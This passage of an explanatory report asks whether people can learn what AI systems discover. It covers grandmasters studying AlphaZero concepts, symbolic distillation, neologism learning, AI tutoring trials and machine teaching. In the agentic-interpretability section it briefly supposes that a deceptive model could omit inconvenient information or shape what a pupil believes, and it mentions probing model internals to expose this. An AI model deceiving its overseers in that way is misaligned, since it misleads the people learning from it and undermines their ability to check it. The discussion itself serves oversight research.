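The approach assumes that the network represents concepts as linear directions. Schut and colleagues call this a strong assumption and defend it by citing similar methods that have found many complex concepts in other networks. They accept that the approach will miss any concept the network stores nonlinearly.

### Filtering for teachability and novelty

The optimisation yields far more vectors than anyone could study, and many represent familiar ideas or apply to only one position. To favour knowledge that AlphaZero learned late in training, the researchers used positions where two versions of the program, 75 Elo points apart, chose different moves. They then applied two filters to the resulting vectors.

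The *teachability* filter tests whether another network can learn the concept from examples. The researchers first collected *prototypes*, which are positions where AlphaZero's preferred line satisfies the inequalities for that concept's vector. The student network was a snapshot of AlphaZero from earlier in its training. It had to be able to play chess without having already learned the concept, so the researchers used the latest snapshot that agreed with the finished program on fewer than 20% of the prototypes. They trained the student to imitate the finished program's move probabilities on a random selection of the prototypes, then tested it on the rest. This step removed 97.6% of the candidate concepts.

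For the remaining concepts, fifty passes through a small set of prototypes brought the student to a level that AlphaZero had needed between 10,000 and 250,000 further training iterations of self-play to reach. Students that practised on random positions from AlphaZero's games improved much less. However, students that studied a concept's prototypes also did better on random positions than students that had studied random positions. The prototypes may therefore teach a good deal about playing like AlphaZero in general, as well as whatever single idea they share.

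The *novelty* filter compares two ways of rebuilding a concept vector, from directions typical of human games ($u_i^{h}$) and from directions typical of AlphaZero's ($u_i^{a}$). The score is the difference between the two errors when each attempt may use *k* directions:

$$\min_{\beta}\Big\lVert v-\sum_{i=1}^{k}\beta_i u_i^{h}\Big\rVert^2-\min_{\gamma}\Big\lVert v-\sum_{i=1}^{k}\gamma_i u_i^{a}\Big\rVert^2$$

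A positive score means AlphaZero's games describe the concept better than human games do. The researchers kept a concept only if the score was positive at every value of *k* they tried, which removed 27.1% of the concepts that had passed the first filter. Out of every 1,000 candidates, about 24 passed the first filter and 17 or 18 passed both.

Calling a concept "novel" is a modest claim here, because grandmasters might have thought of the idea but seldom had a chance to play it, or known all its parts but never combined them in that kind of position. Schut and colleagues admit that people will disagree about what counts as new in chess, and they chose a numerical score partly to avoid that argument.

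### What the grandmasters did

The four players were among the top 0.004% of ranked players, and all held or had held world championship titles. Each worked on three or four concepts, with four puzzles per concept in each phase. In phase 1 they solved puzzles without help. In phase 2 they saw the same puzzles again with AlphaZero's preferred lines, but no explanation in words. In phase 3 they solved new puzzles on the same concepts. Nobody told them which concept a puzzle belonged to, and the researchers divided the puzzles between phases 1 and 3 at random. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's.

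| Grandmaster | Before study | After study | Change in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 | +42 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 | +25 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 | +17 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 | +9 |

The paper prints the last change as 6%, but going from 6 of 16 to 7 of 15 is a rise of nine percentage points. Together, the players went from 13 right answers out of 52 (25%) to 24 out of 51 (47%).

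In one of the puzzles, the grandmaster brought White's bishop to a natural square near the centre. AlphaZero first moves it further out, where a Black pawn can chase it away, and then retreats it to the square the grandmaster had chosen. The detour is worthwhile, though it looks like a waste of time, because the pawn's advance weakens the shelter of Black's king. A few moves later, White can give up the queen for a knight and a bishop and have the better position. The same sacrifice would lose if the pawn had not moved.

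In another puzzle for the same concept, White makes a quiet queen move to prepare to advance a pawn in front of its king, which players normally avoid. The researchers' best description is that the concept exploits the opponent's weaknesses for strategic and preventive purposes, often by improving the placement of White's pieces. They concede it is "perhaps not immediately clear" what the two puzzles have in common. The grandmaster who studied this concept solved none of four puzzles before studying it and two of four afterwards.

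If that gain is real, the understanding is odd, because the player could sometimes extend the idea to a new position (the fourth degree set out earlier) even though nobody could confidently state the idea in brief (the third). A chess player can manage without such a statement, but a community would have more trouble, because people could pass the idea on only by showing others the same puzzles and hoping they picked it up.

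### How far the gains can be trusted

All four players improved, but the sample is very small. Of the 13 concepts, performance rose on eight, stayed level on three and fell on two. If study had made no difference and each change was as likely to be up as down, at least eight of the ten changes would be rises about 5% of the time.

Schut and colleagues report an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept, with a standard error of 0.12, and call it statistically significant. That standard error looks too small. Scores rose for eight concepts, stayed the same for three and fell for two, for a total gain of 11 puzzles. With those results, the standard error can't be below about 0.32 if it is calculated across concepts in the usual way. The gain might still pass the conventional test for significance, but by a much smaller margin than with the published standard error. The researchers say that their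 results are only a proof of concept and that statistical conclusions would require a larger study.

It is harder to tell whether practice alone could explain the gains. These players have solved puzzles all their lives, so another dozen would hardly make them stronger. But seeing AlphaZero's answers to a dozen puzzles may have taught them something simpler than the concepts, namely that in this exercise the natural move is usually wrong and a slow, strange one is often right. The researchers raise this possibility themselves, and reply that top players look for non-obvious ideas anyway and are harder to prime than weaker ones. That is reasonable, but a world-class player who scores 0 out of 12 on the first test was evidently not looking for the right kind of non-obvious idea.

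A control condition for the grandmasters would have helped. The researchers had used one with the networks, giving some student networks random positions to study. A simple version for the grandmasters would have been to test each player on another player's concepts as well. If study had raised scores equally on both sets, priming would be the better explanation. Each player studied a different set of concepts, which let the researchers try more concepts but meant that each concept was taught to only one player. If the score on a concept fell, the concept may be hard to teach, it may have gone to the wrong grandmaster, or its second batch of puzzles may have been harder.

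The researchers think that unlimited study time might have brought deeper insight, so the time limit may have led the study to understate how much the players could learn. They also suggest letting players try their own moves against AlphaZero and see its replies. But the researchers did not retest the players later, so nobody knows whether they kept what they had learned.

Chess also suits this kind of experiment unusually well. The rules are fixed, the program can supply an answer to any position, and the pupils have trained since childhood to learn patterns from examples without verbal explanation. A biologist looking at 12 examples of proteins that a machine ranks highly would have much less to go on. The study provides some evidence that experts can learn from a machine's internal concepts, but very little basis for predicting how often they would succeed in another field.

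### Turning a network into a formula

For physicists, an equation is a more familiar way to express a compact idea. *Symbolic distillation* trains a neural network on data and then looks for a short formula that behaves like the network or one part of it. This search is called symbolic regression. A program combines variables and operations into candidate formulas, keeps the ones that are accurate and short, recombines them and repeats. The search works badly with many variables because the number of possible formulas becomes enormous.

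Cranmer, Sanchez-Gonzalez and colleagues (2020), in *Discovering Symbolic Models from Deep Learning with Inductive Biases*, avoided the explosion in candidate formulas by building the network in separable pieces. In their design for moving particles, one piece computes a "message" for each pair of particles. The network adds up the messages that arrive at a particle, and another piece turns the sum into the particle's acceleration. In Newton's mechanics, likewise, the forces between pairs add up to a net force on each body, which determines its acceleration. If the network has learned physics in this form, its messages should be the forces, and a formula fitted to the message function should be the force law. If each of two pieces has a billion candidate formulas, searching for both formulas at once means considering 10¹⁸ combinations, while searching for them separately means considering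 only two billion candidates.

The network's messages also have to be simple. Cranmer and colleagues compared the messages with the true forces using R², which is 1 for a perfect match and 0 for none. Networks with 100 unrestricted message components scored no higher than 0.036. With a penalty that pushed unneeded components towards zero, they scored between 0.977 and 1.000 for springs and for two gravity-like forces. For electric charges, networks with the same penalty scored only 0.004 and 0.002, while networks with only as many components as the space had dimensions scored 0.947 and 0.980. The researchers could tell which design had worked because they knew the true forces. A physicist with an unsolved problem would have to judge by how well the network predicts and how the formula looks.

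They did try one unsolved problem, which was to predict how concentrated dark matter is in one place from the clumps around it. The network learned to do this from a detailed simulation, and symbolic regression turned what it had learned into a formula that was new to astronomers. Formulas extracted this way predicted better than the original network on data unlike the training data, which is a good sign that they had captured something real.

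Later work has made the method easier to apply. *SymTorch* (2026) presents a general tool for fitting formulas to parts of neural networks. The tool recovers force laws, the solutions of the heat equation and other standard problems, and the chaotic behaviour of a textbook weather-like system, all of which people already understood. *The Physics Behind ML-based Quark-Gluon Taggers* (2025) applies symbolic regression to a network that physicists use to decide whether a spray of particles in a collider began with a quark or a gluon. The search rewards accuracy but penalises every parameter and operation, so it favours compact formulas.

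These methods extract a formula, and the tests measure how well it fits the data. Cranmer and colleagues did not examine whether astronomers who read the dark-matter formula could reason better about dark matter. An equation doesn't guarantee that they could, since physicists could calculate everything about Krenn's detector designs and still not say why the designs worked. The formula is also limited to the variables and operations that somebody gives the search. The quark-gluon study deliberately used known physical quantities. That makes the answer readable, but an idea that needs a quantity nobody has defined will come out as a clumsy approximation in terms of the known ones.

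### New words for machine concepts

Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025) argue in their position paper, *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, that humans and machines have different concepts, so understanding AI is partly a problem of communication. They propose that people coin *neologisms*, or new words, for concepts that lack one. A good neologism would be general enough to reuse and specific enough to carry precise information. Chess terms such as "fork" and "pin" already save players a long description and make the patterns easier to notice.

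Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues (2025), in *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*, tested a way of doing this with language models, which represent each word as a list of numbers called an embedding. The researchers froze an existing model, Gemma-3-4B-IT, added a new word, and trained only that word's embedding. They used 2,100 training examples for each new word. Each example paired an ordinary question, followed by a request such as "Give me a ⟨new word⟩ answer", with a response that showed the intended concept, such as flattery or brevity.

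The new words controlled the model well, closing on average 92% of the gap between its usual behaviour and the examples across seven concepts. The researchers then asked the model what each word meant, although its training had included no definitions. For the word trained on wrong answers, Gemma answered "a lack of complete, coherent, or meaningful answers". The researchers checked such descriptions with *plug-in evaluation*, which replaces the new word with the description and measures whether the model behaves the same way. The longer descriptions closed 83% of the gap on average. For a word that made the model say "like" more often, the description closed only 32% of the gap, compared with 103% for the word itself.

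Single-word synonyms did worse, and one was very strange. Gemma listed "lack" as a synonym for a new word that meant "answer in one sentence". When the researchers asked Gemma for "a lack answer", its average response fell from 42.9 sentences to 15.8. The median response from Gemini-2.5-Flash, a different model that had never seen the new word, fell from 37 sentences to 4. The researchers call such a term a *machine-only synonym* because it works reliably on models but doesn't have that meaning for people.

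A model's explanation can be in plain English and accurate by a machine's standards, yet still mislead a person trying to learn from it. Plug-in evaluation shows that a description works on a model, and "lack" would pass it fairly well, but a reader who took that description at face value would learn the wrong thing.

These experiments taught concepts to a language model and did not test people. Most were human concepts that the researchers had chosen, so people were mostly teaching the machine. One exception was a word for responses to which a stronger Gemini model would assign a higher probability, a machine's standard with no obvious human name. Related work has also mostly pursued control. *Concept Tokens* (2026) trains a new embedding from written definitions of a concept and uses it to increase or reduce behaviours such as hallucination (making things up). *Neologism Learning as a Parameter-Efficient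 Alternative to Fine-Tuning for Model Steering* (2025) compares new words with retraining as ways to steer a model.

*Because we have LLMs, we Can and Should Pursue Agentic Interpretability* (2025) proposes testing whether a person can learn a language model's concept, such as an imaginary "superhuman chess concept 23". The model would teach the concept in conversation, giving examples and making up quizzes to find out what the person had missed. The person would then predict whether the concept applies to new cases, and the examiner would compare those predictions with the model's own answers. Such a test would reveal the problem with "lack", because a person who had learned only that word would not know which answers it described.

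### What the filters leave out

The grandmasters improved on eight of the 13 concepts, which shows that people can learn some of what AlphaZero knows and they don't. We can't use that rate of about 60% to estimate how much of this knowledge is teachable, because the 13 were chosen from what remained after a search had discarded more than 98% of its candidates, partly for failing a test of teachability.

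The 98% also isn't an estimate of what people can't learn, because some of those candidates were probably familiar to any strong player and some applied to only one position. The search did not cover concepts that don't lie along a straight line in the network, or plans that depend on several concepts at once.

The teachability filter also used a neural network as the student instead of a human. The student was an earlier version of its teacher, so it already represented chess in nearly the same way. It might easily learn a concept that no grandmaster could, or fail to learn one that a grandmaster would pick up from a single game. *Beyond Proxy Metrics* (2026) offers some evidence on whether models can stand in for human learners. In an earlier experiment, people had learned to predict blood alcohol levels using one of three kinds of explanation, and the three groups scored 59.0%, 61.4% and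 63.6%. Eight of 14 language models given the equivalent task ranked the three kinds in the same order as the people had, much better than the one in six expected from guessing. But learning a simple formula that scientists have long known is very different from learning an idea that no person has yet had.

Researchers also select which fields to work in. Symbolic distillation has done best in physics, where short laws are common and the right answer is often known. *Experimental Evidence for the Propagation and Preservation of Machine Discoveries* (2025) argues that a machine's strategy can enter human culture only if people can recognise that it is better, learn it and pass it on. It contrasts AlphaGo and AlphaZero, whose play has influenced human players, with AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins at a superhuman level but has "not (yet)" given biologists new intuitions. The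 paper classes AlphaFold as an unlearnable discovery. That may be premature, because biologists would also lack new intuitions if nobody had tried hard enough to extract them.

To estimate the share of AlphaZero's ideas that people can learn, researchers would have to stop filtering which ideas they try to teach. They could randomly sample positions where AlphaZero finds a better move than grandmasters do, try to teach whatever lies behind each move, and count both successes and failures. Even then, a failure would show only that a particular pupil did not learn the idea by that method in the time allowed.

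## AI tutoring: how much faster and further people learn

The grandmasters who studied AlphaZero's ideas had no teacher. A tutor who answered their questions and noticed what each had missed might have helped them learn more, and language models can now hold that kind of conversation. Researchers have studied tutoring for decades, but mostly with school and university students.

A tutor might help people learn faster, or might take them further than they would ever get alone. Faster learning would let a legibility cap rise more often. But if there is a level people can't get past by ordinary study, only the second kind of help would raise it.

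### Bloom's two sigmas

In 1984 Benjamin Bloom, an educational psychologist at the University of Chicago, claimed that one-to-one tutoring raised students' achievement by two standard deviations (SDs), or "sigmas", a measure of how widely scores are spread. A gain that large would lift an average student above about 98% of those taught in the ordinary way. Schools can't afford a tutor for every child, so Bloom challenged educators to find a cheaper method that worked nearly as well. Software makers have promised such a method since the 1980s.

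Education Next's *Two-Sigma Tutoring* traces the number to the dissertations of two of Bloom's students, Joanne Anania and Arthur Burke. They randomly assigned children to ordinary class teaching, to a tutor, or to "mastery learning", which adds quizzes and corrective feedback to class teaching. The children spent three weeks on probability or map-making, subjects chosen because they were unfamiliar. The tutored children finished two SD ahead of the ordinary classes, but they also had extra quizzes, with feedback and a second quiz for any child who scored below 80% (in Anania's study) or 90% (in Burke's). The mastery-learning children, who had the quizzes and feedback but no tutor, finished about 1.1 SD ahead, so quizzing and correction seem to account for roughly half of the tutored children's gain.

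Larger bodies of evidence show smaller gains. A 1982 review of 65 tutoring studies found an average gain of 0.33 SD, and a 2020 review of 96 found 0.37 SD, with no study reaching 2 SD. Large programmes have had even weaker results. According to the SCALE Initiative's *Why Hasn’t Tutoring Been More Effective?*, several evaluations of programmes set up after the pandemic found smaller effects than expected, or none.

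These averages may be too low for people trying to keep up with a machine. In the 1982 review, tutoring raised scores by 0.84 SD on narrow tests written by the researchers, but by only 0.27 SD on broad standardised tests. The broad tests are a better measure of whether a child has improved at mathematics. But the larger figure is the closer comparison for a panel of engineers learning a new rule for the electricity grid, because they start from almost nothing and are examined only on that rule. If half of Bloom's effect came from testing people, correcting their mistakes and testing them again, a panel could get that half without AI.

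### Trials of AI tutors

*AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (LearnLM Team at Google and Eedi, 2025) reports a trial with 165 pupils aged 13 to 15 at five British schools. Eedi runs an online mathematics platform, and LearnLM is a language model that Google trained for teaching. When a pupil got the first question of a unit wrong, the platform offered a pre-written hint, a chat with a human tutor, or a chat with LearnLM. The pupil then tried the same question again and later moved on to the next topic.

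| Share of pupils who | Written hint | Human tutor | LearnLM with a human supervisor |
|---|---|---|---|
| corrected the mistake on the second attempt | 65.4% | 91.2% | 93.0% |
| answered the first question of the next topic correctly | 56.2% | 60.7% | 66.2% |

The second row matters more, because a pupil can correct a mistake by following the tutor's lead. LearnLM's advantage over human tutors in that row was 5.5 percentage points, with a 95% interval from −1.4 to 12.4, so the true difference could be zero. A human tutor also read every message LearnLM drafted before the pupil saw it, so the trial did not test an AI tutor by itself. These tutors sent about three quarters of the drafts with no change or a trivial one, and most often stepped in because LearnLM kept asking questions after the pupil had lost patience. Tutor CoPilot, an earlier system that Wang and colleagues tested in 2024,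 also assisted human tutors rather than replacing them.

*StudentBench* (Northcutt, Hasmani and colleagues, 2026), a trial by researchers at the company Handshake AI, tested AI tutors without human supervision. For an hour, 2,383 people either studied for the GRE, an admissions test for graduate schools, or watched unrelated videos as a control group. Those who studied either chatted with one of 13 AI tutors or had a video call with an expert human tutor. The AI groups gained 6.15 percentage points more than the control group, which is one and a half to two extra correct answers out of 27. Their average gain was within 0.6 points of the human tutors' groups, close enough to pass a statistical test of equivalence for the two sections combined and for mathematics, but not for the verbal section. One small model did as well as the human tutors for under seven cents a session. Everybody took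 the final test straight after the hour, so the trial can't show how much they remembered a month later.

The largest trial lasted much longer. Li, Bray and colleagues (2026), in *Instructor-designed AI improves learning in a randomized trial across 19 universities*, studied 7,200 students in 55 classes on statistics, data analysis and similar subjects. Each instructor designed AI tools for their class, such as a coach that asks questions or a simulated client to interview, and the researchers randomly chose which classes would start at once and which a term later. Scores in exams without AI rose by 0.32 SD, with a 95% interval from 0.06 to 0.59. The researchers detected no increase in student satisfaction or engagement. The trial was too small to show which tools worked. It also had no group of instructors who redesigned their courses without AI, so some of the gain may come from the extra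 thought instructors gave to their teaching.

Other recent trials also found gains. *Evaluating AI Tutoring at the Speed of Innovation* (2026) reports a gain of 0.33 SD for British pupils who revised science with an AI tutor, but 31% of the 929 pupils did not take the final test, and more of those missing were from the control group. In *Effective Personalized AI Tutors via LLM-Guided Reinforcement Learning* (2026), students whose software chose each new problem to suit them scored 0.15 SD higher in a written exam than students who worked through a fixed sequence.

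*Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (Contractor and Reyes, 2026) pooled 14 other experiments that ended with an unaided test and found an average gain of 0.19 standard deviations, with an interval from 0.08 to 0.29. The best current guess is therefore that access to AI lifts an average student from the 50th percentile to around the 58th, and that a well-designed tool may do a little better. Human tutoring in ordinary programmes achieves about the same gain but costs far more.

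The meta-analysis *Exploring the effect of GenAI on learning outcomes in higher education* found no significant difference between studies that used ChatGPT-3.5 and studies that used the more capable ChatGPT-4, though both models are now old. The suggested explanation is that university exercises rarely needed anything the weaker model couldn't do. A model's capability would matter more for tutoring people in newly discovered mathematics.

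### Faster, and perhaps further

Standard deviations are an awkward unit for learning speed because they measure how far apart students are, not how long learning takes. In many trials, students also choose how long to study. Kestin and colleagues (2025), for example, compared an AI tutor with in-class active learning in a college physics course. Contractor and Reyes point out that such a design mixes changes in study time with changes in how much students learn per minute.

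Contractor and Reyes gave 211 undergraduates up to 35 minutes to learn about blockchain, carbon capture or gene editing and to write an essay. Half could use AI. Students without it improved by about 1.02 SD over the session, and students with it scored 0.28 SD higher than that on a test taken without AI, so they learned about a quarter more in the same time. However, more of the AI group admitted to breaking the rules of the test, and the gain falls to 0.15 SD when students who admitted it are excluded. A week later the AI group was still 0.21 SD ahead, although chance could explain a difference of that size.

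In the invented example, the grid engineers' study took up four of the ten weeks. If an AI tutor made that study a quarter more productive, the four weeks would shrink to a little over three, and the whole step to about nine. A tutor good enough for the first panel to pass would save more, since nobody would need the second round. But most of the ten weeks is spent waiting to see whether people remember, and a tutor cannot shorten that wait.

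Northcutt and colleagues hope for "recursive human self-improvement", in which teaching technology makes people more capable, and they then use the technology better and gain even more from it. Their trial tests only the first step, whether the technology helps people learn. If the later steps also worked, a gain of a quarter could grow with each round, and people would have a much better chance of keeping up with a machine that is also improving.

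It is harder to test whether tutoring takes people further. These trials stop after a fixed time, and a student who is ahead at that point may have learned faster without being able to go further. Researchers would have to let both groups study until neither improved any more, then compare their levels. The grandmaster study comes closest to such a test. After decades of training, the grandmasters had presumably learned most of what ordinary study could give them, and all four still did better after studying AlphaZero's lines, though the doubts about practice and priming remain.

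### When the AI does the work

AI help can also leave people knowing less. *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024) describes a trial with nearly a thousand high-school students. According to PsyPost's *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning*, they were in about fifty classrooms of a large school in Turkey. In math practice sessions, some students had only their usual materials, some had GPT-4 in an ordinary chat window, and some had a version that gave teacher-written hints and withheld solutions. All the students then took an exam without AI.

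The ordinary chat window raised students' practice grades by 48%, but on the exam, taken without AI, they did 17% worse than students who had never had it. The version with hints raised practice grades by 127%, with no detectable loss and no reported gain on the exam. A person's performance with AI is therefore very poor evidence of what that person has learned. Students who had used AI also overestimated how much they had learned, according to Knowledge at Wharton.

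The usual explanation is that people learn through effort, and a complete answer removes the need for it. A student who gets a hint still has to find the next step, notice when it fails and try another, while one who gets the solution can just copy it. Contractor and Reyes turn this into a small economic model in which a student divides effort between reading for an essay and writing it, and learns from both. AI used as a tutor makes each minute of reading more productive. But AI can also write the essay, and then the student's own work no longer improves the result, so a student who mainly wants a good grade will read less as well as write less. Whether AI helps depends on which effect is larger, and that depends partly on how much the student values knowing the subject.

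The chat logs from their experiment fit this. Students who had the AI write for them handed in essays rated 1.50 SD above those of students without AI, but a week later, writing alone, they did no better. There were only about six of these students, though, and they had chosen to use the AI that way, so they may have been less interested from the start. Better evidence comes from six experiments that Contractor and Reyes collected, including Bastani's. In each, researchers randomly selected some users of an AI tool and steered them towards doing more of the thinking themselves. This raised later test scores in four of the six experiments, by 0.13 to 0.78 SD.

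*Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) describes a trial in which 968 participants practised talking empathetically to people while the AI only judged and guided them. They improved by 0.98 standard deviations. However, according to the review, researchers have randomised what the software does but have hardly observed how hard people think. It is therefore plausible that hints work by making people think, but no trial has shown this directly.

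A panel preparing for the examination that raises a legibility cap should use a tutor that holds back answers, and should practise without the tutor before the examination. A tutor that solves the practice cases for the panel could make its members feel ready but leave them worse prepared than if they had struggled through the written explanation without a tutor.

### Teaching experts what nobody else knows

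In nearly all of these trials, novices learn something that other people have understood for years. To keep pace with AI discovery, experts would have to learn things so new that no textbook covers them and no human teacher has mastered them.

The successful tutors relied heavily on people who knew the subject. With each question, LearnLM received the pupil's wrong answer and an explanation of the misunderstanding behind it. Teachers wrote the hints for Bastani's safer version, and university instructors designed the tools in the trial by Li and colleagues. Supervisors knew school mathematics, so they could check LearnLM's 3,617 draft messages, in which they found only five factual errors. But if an AI system has found a rule for the grid and 20 engineers are the first people to study it, nobody can say which misunderstandings are common or write hints for them. And if the tutor is wrong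 about why the rule works, the engineers will learn the error. A simulator would expose such an error only if it changed a prediction.

The learners are different as well. In some medical reviews that mention experts, the experts are the teachers. *Real-Time Intelligent Coaching Versus Human Expert Instruction in Surgical Skills Training* combines three trials with 281 medical students who had no surgical experience. *Artificial intelligence augmented tutoring vs expert instruction* finds a small advantage for AI over expert teachers on simulated operations, and rates the certainty of that evidence as low.

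Evidence about working professionals is scarce and mixed. Contractor and Reyes cite an experiment by David Autor and colleagues in which patent lawyers used an AI assistant for drafting. Senior lawyers who had used the assistant later did better work on their own, but junior lawyers did not. According to Autor's registration of the trial, *AI & Expertise research with patent lawyers*, the lawyers were also to be trained to use the tool, so the gain may not come from the tool alone. Still, the result is encouraging for a panel of specialists. Perhaps senior lawyers can tell good suggestions from bad ones and ask what makes them good, while junior lawyers can only accept them. That explanation would also fit the second link in Northcutt and colleagues' chain, that more capable people get more out of the technology.

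In an experiment by Shen and Tamkin, software developers who used AI while learning an unfamiliar programming library scored substantially worse on a later test without AI than those who had learned without it. Among the AI users, those who asked the assistant to explain its code did better than those who let it do the work. The experiment resembles the problem of keeping pace with discovery because practising programmers were learning something new to them, but the library's human authors already understood it.

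Three of the five supervising tutors interviewed in the British mathematics trial said that reading LearnLM's drafts had made them better teachers. One compared it to watching another teacher and picking up a new way to explain something. The tutors had years of experience, and the trial wasn't meant to teach them. This is a small piece of evidence, and it relies on the tutors' own assessments of their teaching.

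These professionals were all learning things that people already knew. The closest example of people learning something no human knew is the study of AlphaZero's chess concepts, which had four learners and no tutor. Anyone who expects AI tutoring to bring experts up to the frontier of machine knowledge is extrapolating from school mathematics and test preparation. They could be right, since experts are practised learners and a patient tutor should help anyone. But we can't estimate the size of the effect for experts from an effect of 0.2 or 0.3 SD among undergraduates.

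### A tutor that keeps track of what its pupil knows

Been Kim and colleagues at Google DeepMind propose a kind of tutor for this purpose in *Because we have LLMs, we Can and Should Pursue Agentic Interpretability*. In "agentic interpretability", a language model takes the initiative in helping a person understand it through a many-turn conversation, by building a picture of what that person knows. The person in turn builds a picture of how the model works. In most interpretability research, by contrast, the network contributes nothing to the explanation.

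The model's picture of the user matters most. Without one, its explanations rest on guesses about what a listener needs and include extra material in case some of it fits. Kim and colleagues draw on the psychologist Lev Vygotsky, who held that people learn most from tasks that are slightly too hard for them alone but manageable with guidance. They imagine a version of AlphaZero that can talk. It finds that a player understands sacrifices but struggles with slow positional play, introduces a new concept at that boundary, and creates puzzles to suit. The grandmasters got the same puzzles in the same way whatever they had misunderstood. A stepwise cap applies Vygotsky's idea to a whole panel, and a tutor of this kind could apply it to each member.

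This is a position paper, and its examples are hypothetical. The method needs a cooperative model, since a deceptive one could leave out inconvenient information. Kim and colleagues therefore recommend inspecting the network instead where the stakes are high and deception is possible. This seriously limits the method's use for a legibility cap, which people would want most in high-stakes cases. The paper's partial solution is to question a model while researchers alter its internal workings, which would make it harder for the model to keep a false account of itself consistent. The earlier worry about persuasive explanations is also stronger here, because a tutor that can track what its pupil believes can also predict what the pupil will accept.

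An honest model may still be unable to explain itself. Kim and colleagues compare it to a native speaker who forms perfect sentences but can't state the grammar. They suggest that a person could pose test cases and work out the rule together with the model. This seems reasonable for an expert with time to spare, but it means doing research on the model. The quick gains from ordinary tutoring are a poor guide to how long this research would take, because an ordinary tutor already has the explanation.

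The method is hard to evaluate because each learner's replies shape the lesson, so no two people receive the same one. Tailoring lessons to individuals is attractive, but it also makes it hard for a community to share what one expert has understood. Twenty engineers might each come away with their own account of the same rule, adapted to what they already knew. Kim and colleagues propose that the model write a summary at the end, which others can read and criticise. A panel of engineers would probably do better to write the summary themselves, because writing it would show where their accounts disagree.

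### Losing the problems people learn on

Tutoring can advance the frontier of what humans can understand only if there are people trained well enough to work near it, and AI may reduce their number. In many professions, people become experts by first doing the easier work. *Who learns to think like a lawyer* (Cline, 2026) describes how a junior lawyer drafts a memorandum, a senior lawyer corrects it heavily, and the junior revises it. Repeating this over years builds the judgement a senior lawyer needs. If an AI system writes the draft, the firm gets its memorandum sooner, but the junior lawyer misses that practice.

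Relying on AI need not leave people less able to work alone. Daniel Schwarcz, interviewed in the American Arbitration Association's *Can AI Make Lawyers Better?*, expected students who used AI to synthesize legal materials to struggle when they later had to apply the rules without it. They did better than the other students, apparently because the AI had helped them understand the rules. Students may learn more from reading a good synthesis than from writing a bad one. But the result covers only one stage of one task, so we can infer little from it about how people would develop without the ten years of junior work they used to be assigned.

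Schools have the same worry. According to FutureEd's *From the Field*, "Faster Completion, Less Learning", a June 2026 working paper not yet peer reviewed, is part of a growing body of evidence that students use AI to skip the thinking that leads to learning. In a study of Chinese secondary students that Contractor and Reyes cite, the loss in exam scores was concentrated among those who finished their homework fastest. Students who used AI but took as long as everyone else scored the same as students without it.

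Young researchers often train on unsolved problems, which a machine can now solve before they do. Mint reports that after a young mathematician named Stadlmann published a proof about the gaps between prime numbers, several AI companies announced numerically stronger results within days. Terence Tao was relieved that she had published before the problem was "contaminated", and he feared for the future of his discipline. Students can still work on problems that a machine has solved, just as they still prove theorems from the nineteenth century, but they can no longer publish the work, and young researchers need publications to get jobs.

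Contractor and Reyes make a similar point about grades. Before AI, even students who cared only about their grades had to learn something to get good ones. Research careers have worked the same way. Someone who mainly wanted to be famous for a theorem still had to understand enough to prove it, so the field gained an expert as well as a theorem. If an AI system can supply the theorem, the field no longer gains an expert along with it and will have to develop understanding separately.

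Young chess players still train hard because tournaments forbid engines and reward what players can do alone. The AI-free examination that a stepwise cap requires would create a similar reward if a career depended on passing it. But it would still need capable candidates, and the 20 engineers who sat the first examination had learned their trade by writing simpler rules themselves. If AI systems now write those rules too, the next panel may find even rules with six conditions too hard, and the cap would have to come down even though the discoveries are no harder.

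## Curricula built from machine discoveries

Before a tutor can help someone through a lesson, somebody has to decide what the lessons are. If an AI system has produced several hundred results, that means deciding which ones people should learn, from which examples and in what order. Someone writing an ordinary textbook can remember what was confusing about the subject, but nobody has such memories of a machine's results.

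### How few examples a teacher needs

*Machine teaching* is the theory of choosing the examples from which a given learner will learn a target rule fastest. In *Machine Teaching* (2015), the computer scientist Xiaojin Zhu calls it the inverse of machine learning, because the teacher starts with the rule and looks for examples, while a machine learning program starts with examples and looks for the rule. The teacher and the learner can each be a person or a machine.

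Teaching by example is useful when the teacher can't state the rule, which is often the case. *An Overview of Machine Teaching* (Zhu, Singla and colleagues, 2018) describes a geologist who can classify any rock but can't put that judgement directly into a student's head, so she chooses which rocks to show. AlphaZero had a similar limitation with the grandmasters, because it could supply a move for any position but not the reason for it.

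The standard example is a threshold on a line. Suppose a power line trips when its load reaches some threshold, with loads written as numbers from 0 to 1, and an engineer wants to locate the threshold to within an accuracy *e*. There are three ways to learn it:

- *Random examples.* The engineer sees *n* random loads and whether the line tripped at each. Neighbouring loads are about 1/*n* apart, and the threshold could be anywhere between the highest load that held and the lowest that tripped. The engineer therefore needs about 1/*e* examples.
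- *Self-chosen questions.* The engineer tests a load of 0.5, then the middle of whichever half must contain the threshold, and so on. Each test halves the uncertainty, so about log₂(1/*e*) tests are enough.
- *A teacher.* Someone who knows the threshold shows the engineer two loads no more than *e* apart, one just below it and one just above.

| Accuracy wanted | Random examples | Self-chosen questions | Taught examples |
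|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | about 10 | 4 | 2 |
| 0.001 | about 1,000 | 10 | 2 |
| 0.000001 | about 1,000,000 | 20 | 2 |

A teacher's advantage over random experience therefore grows without limit as the learner needs more accuracy. If machine discoveries were like this threshold, people could learn in minutes what took a machine millions of trials to find.

Goldman and Kearns (1992), in *On the Complexity of Teaching*, give a general measure. Let *C* be the set of concepts that the learner considers possible, where a concept is a rule that answers yes or no for every case. A *teaching sequence* for a concept *c* is a list of labelled examples that fits *c* and nothing else in *C*. Writing *T*(*c*) for all such lists and |τ| for the length of a list τ, the *teaching dimension* of *C* is the length of the shortest list for whichever concept is hardest to teach:

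$$\mathrm{TD}(C)=\max_{c\in C}\ \min_{\tau\in T(c)}|\tau|$$

Liu and Zhu (2015), in *The Teaching Dimension of Linear Learners*, work this out for whole-number loads from 1 to 10. To teach "the line trips from 9 upwards", the teacher shows that it holds at 8 and trips at 9, which rules out every other threshold. If the line never trips, showing that it holds at 10 is enough. The teaching dimension is therefore 2. On a continuous line, no finite list of examples can identify an exact threshold for a learner who rules out only the thresholds the examples contradict, which is why the table gives accuracies.

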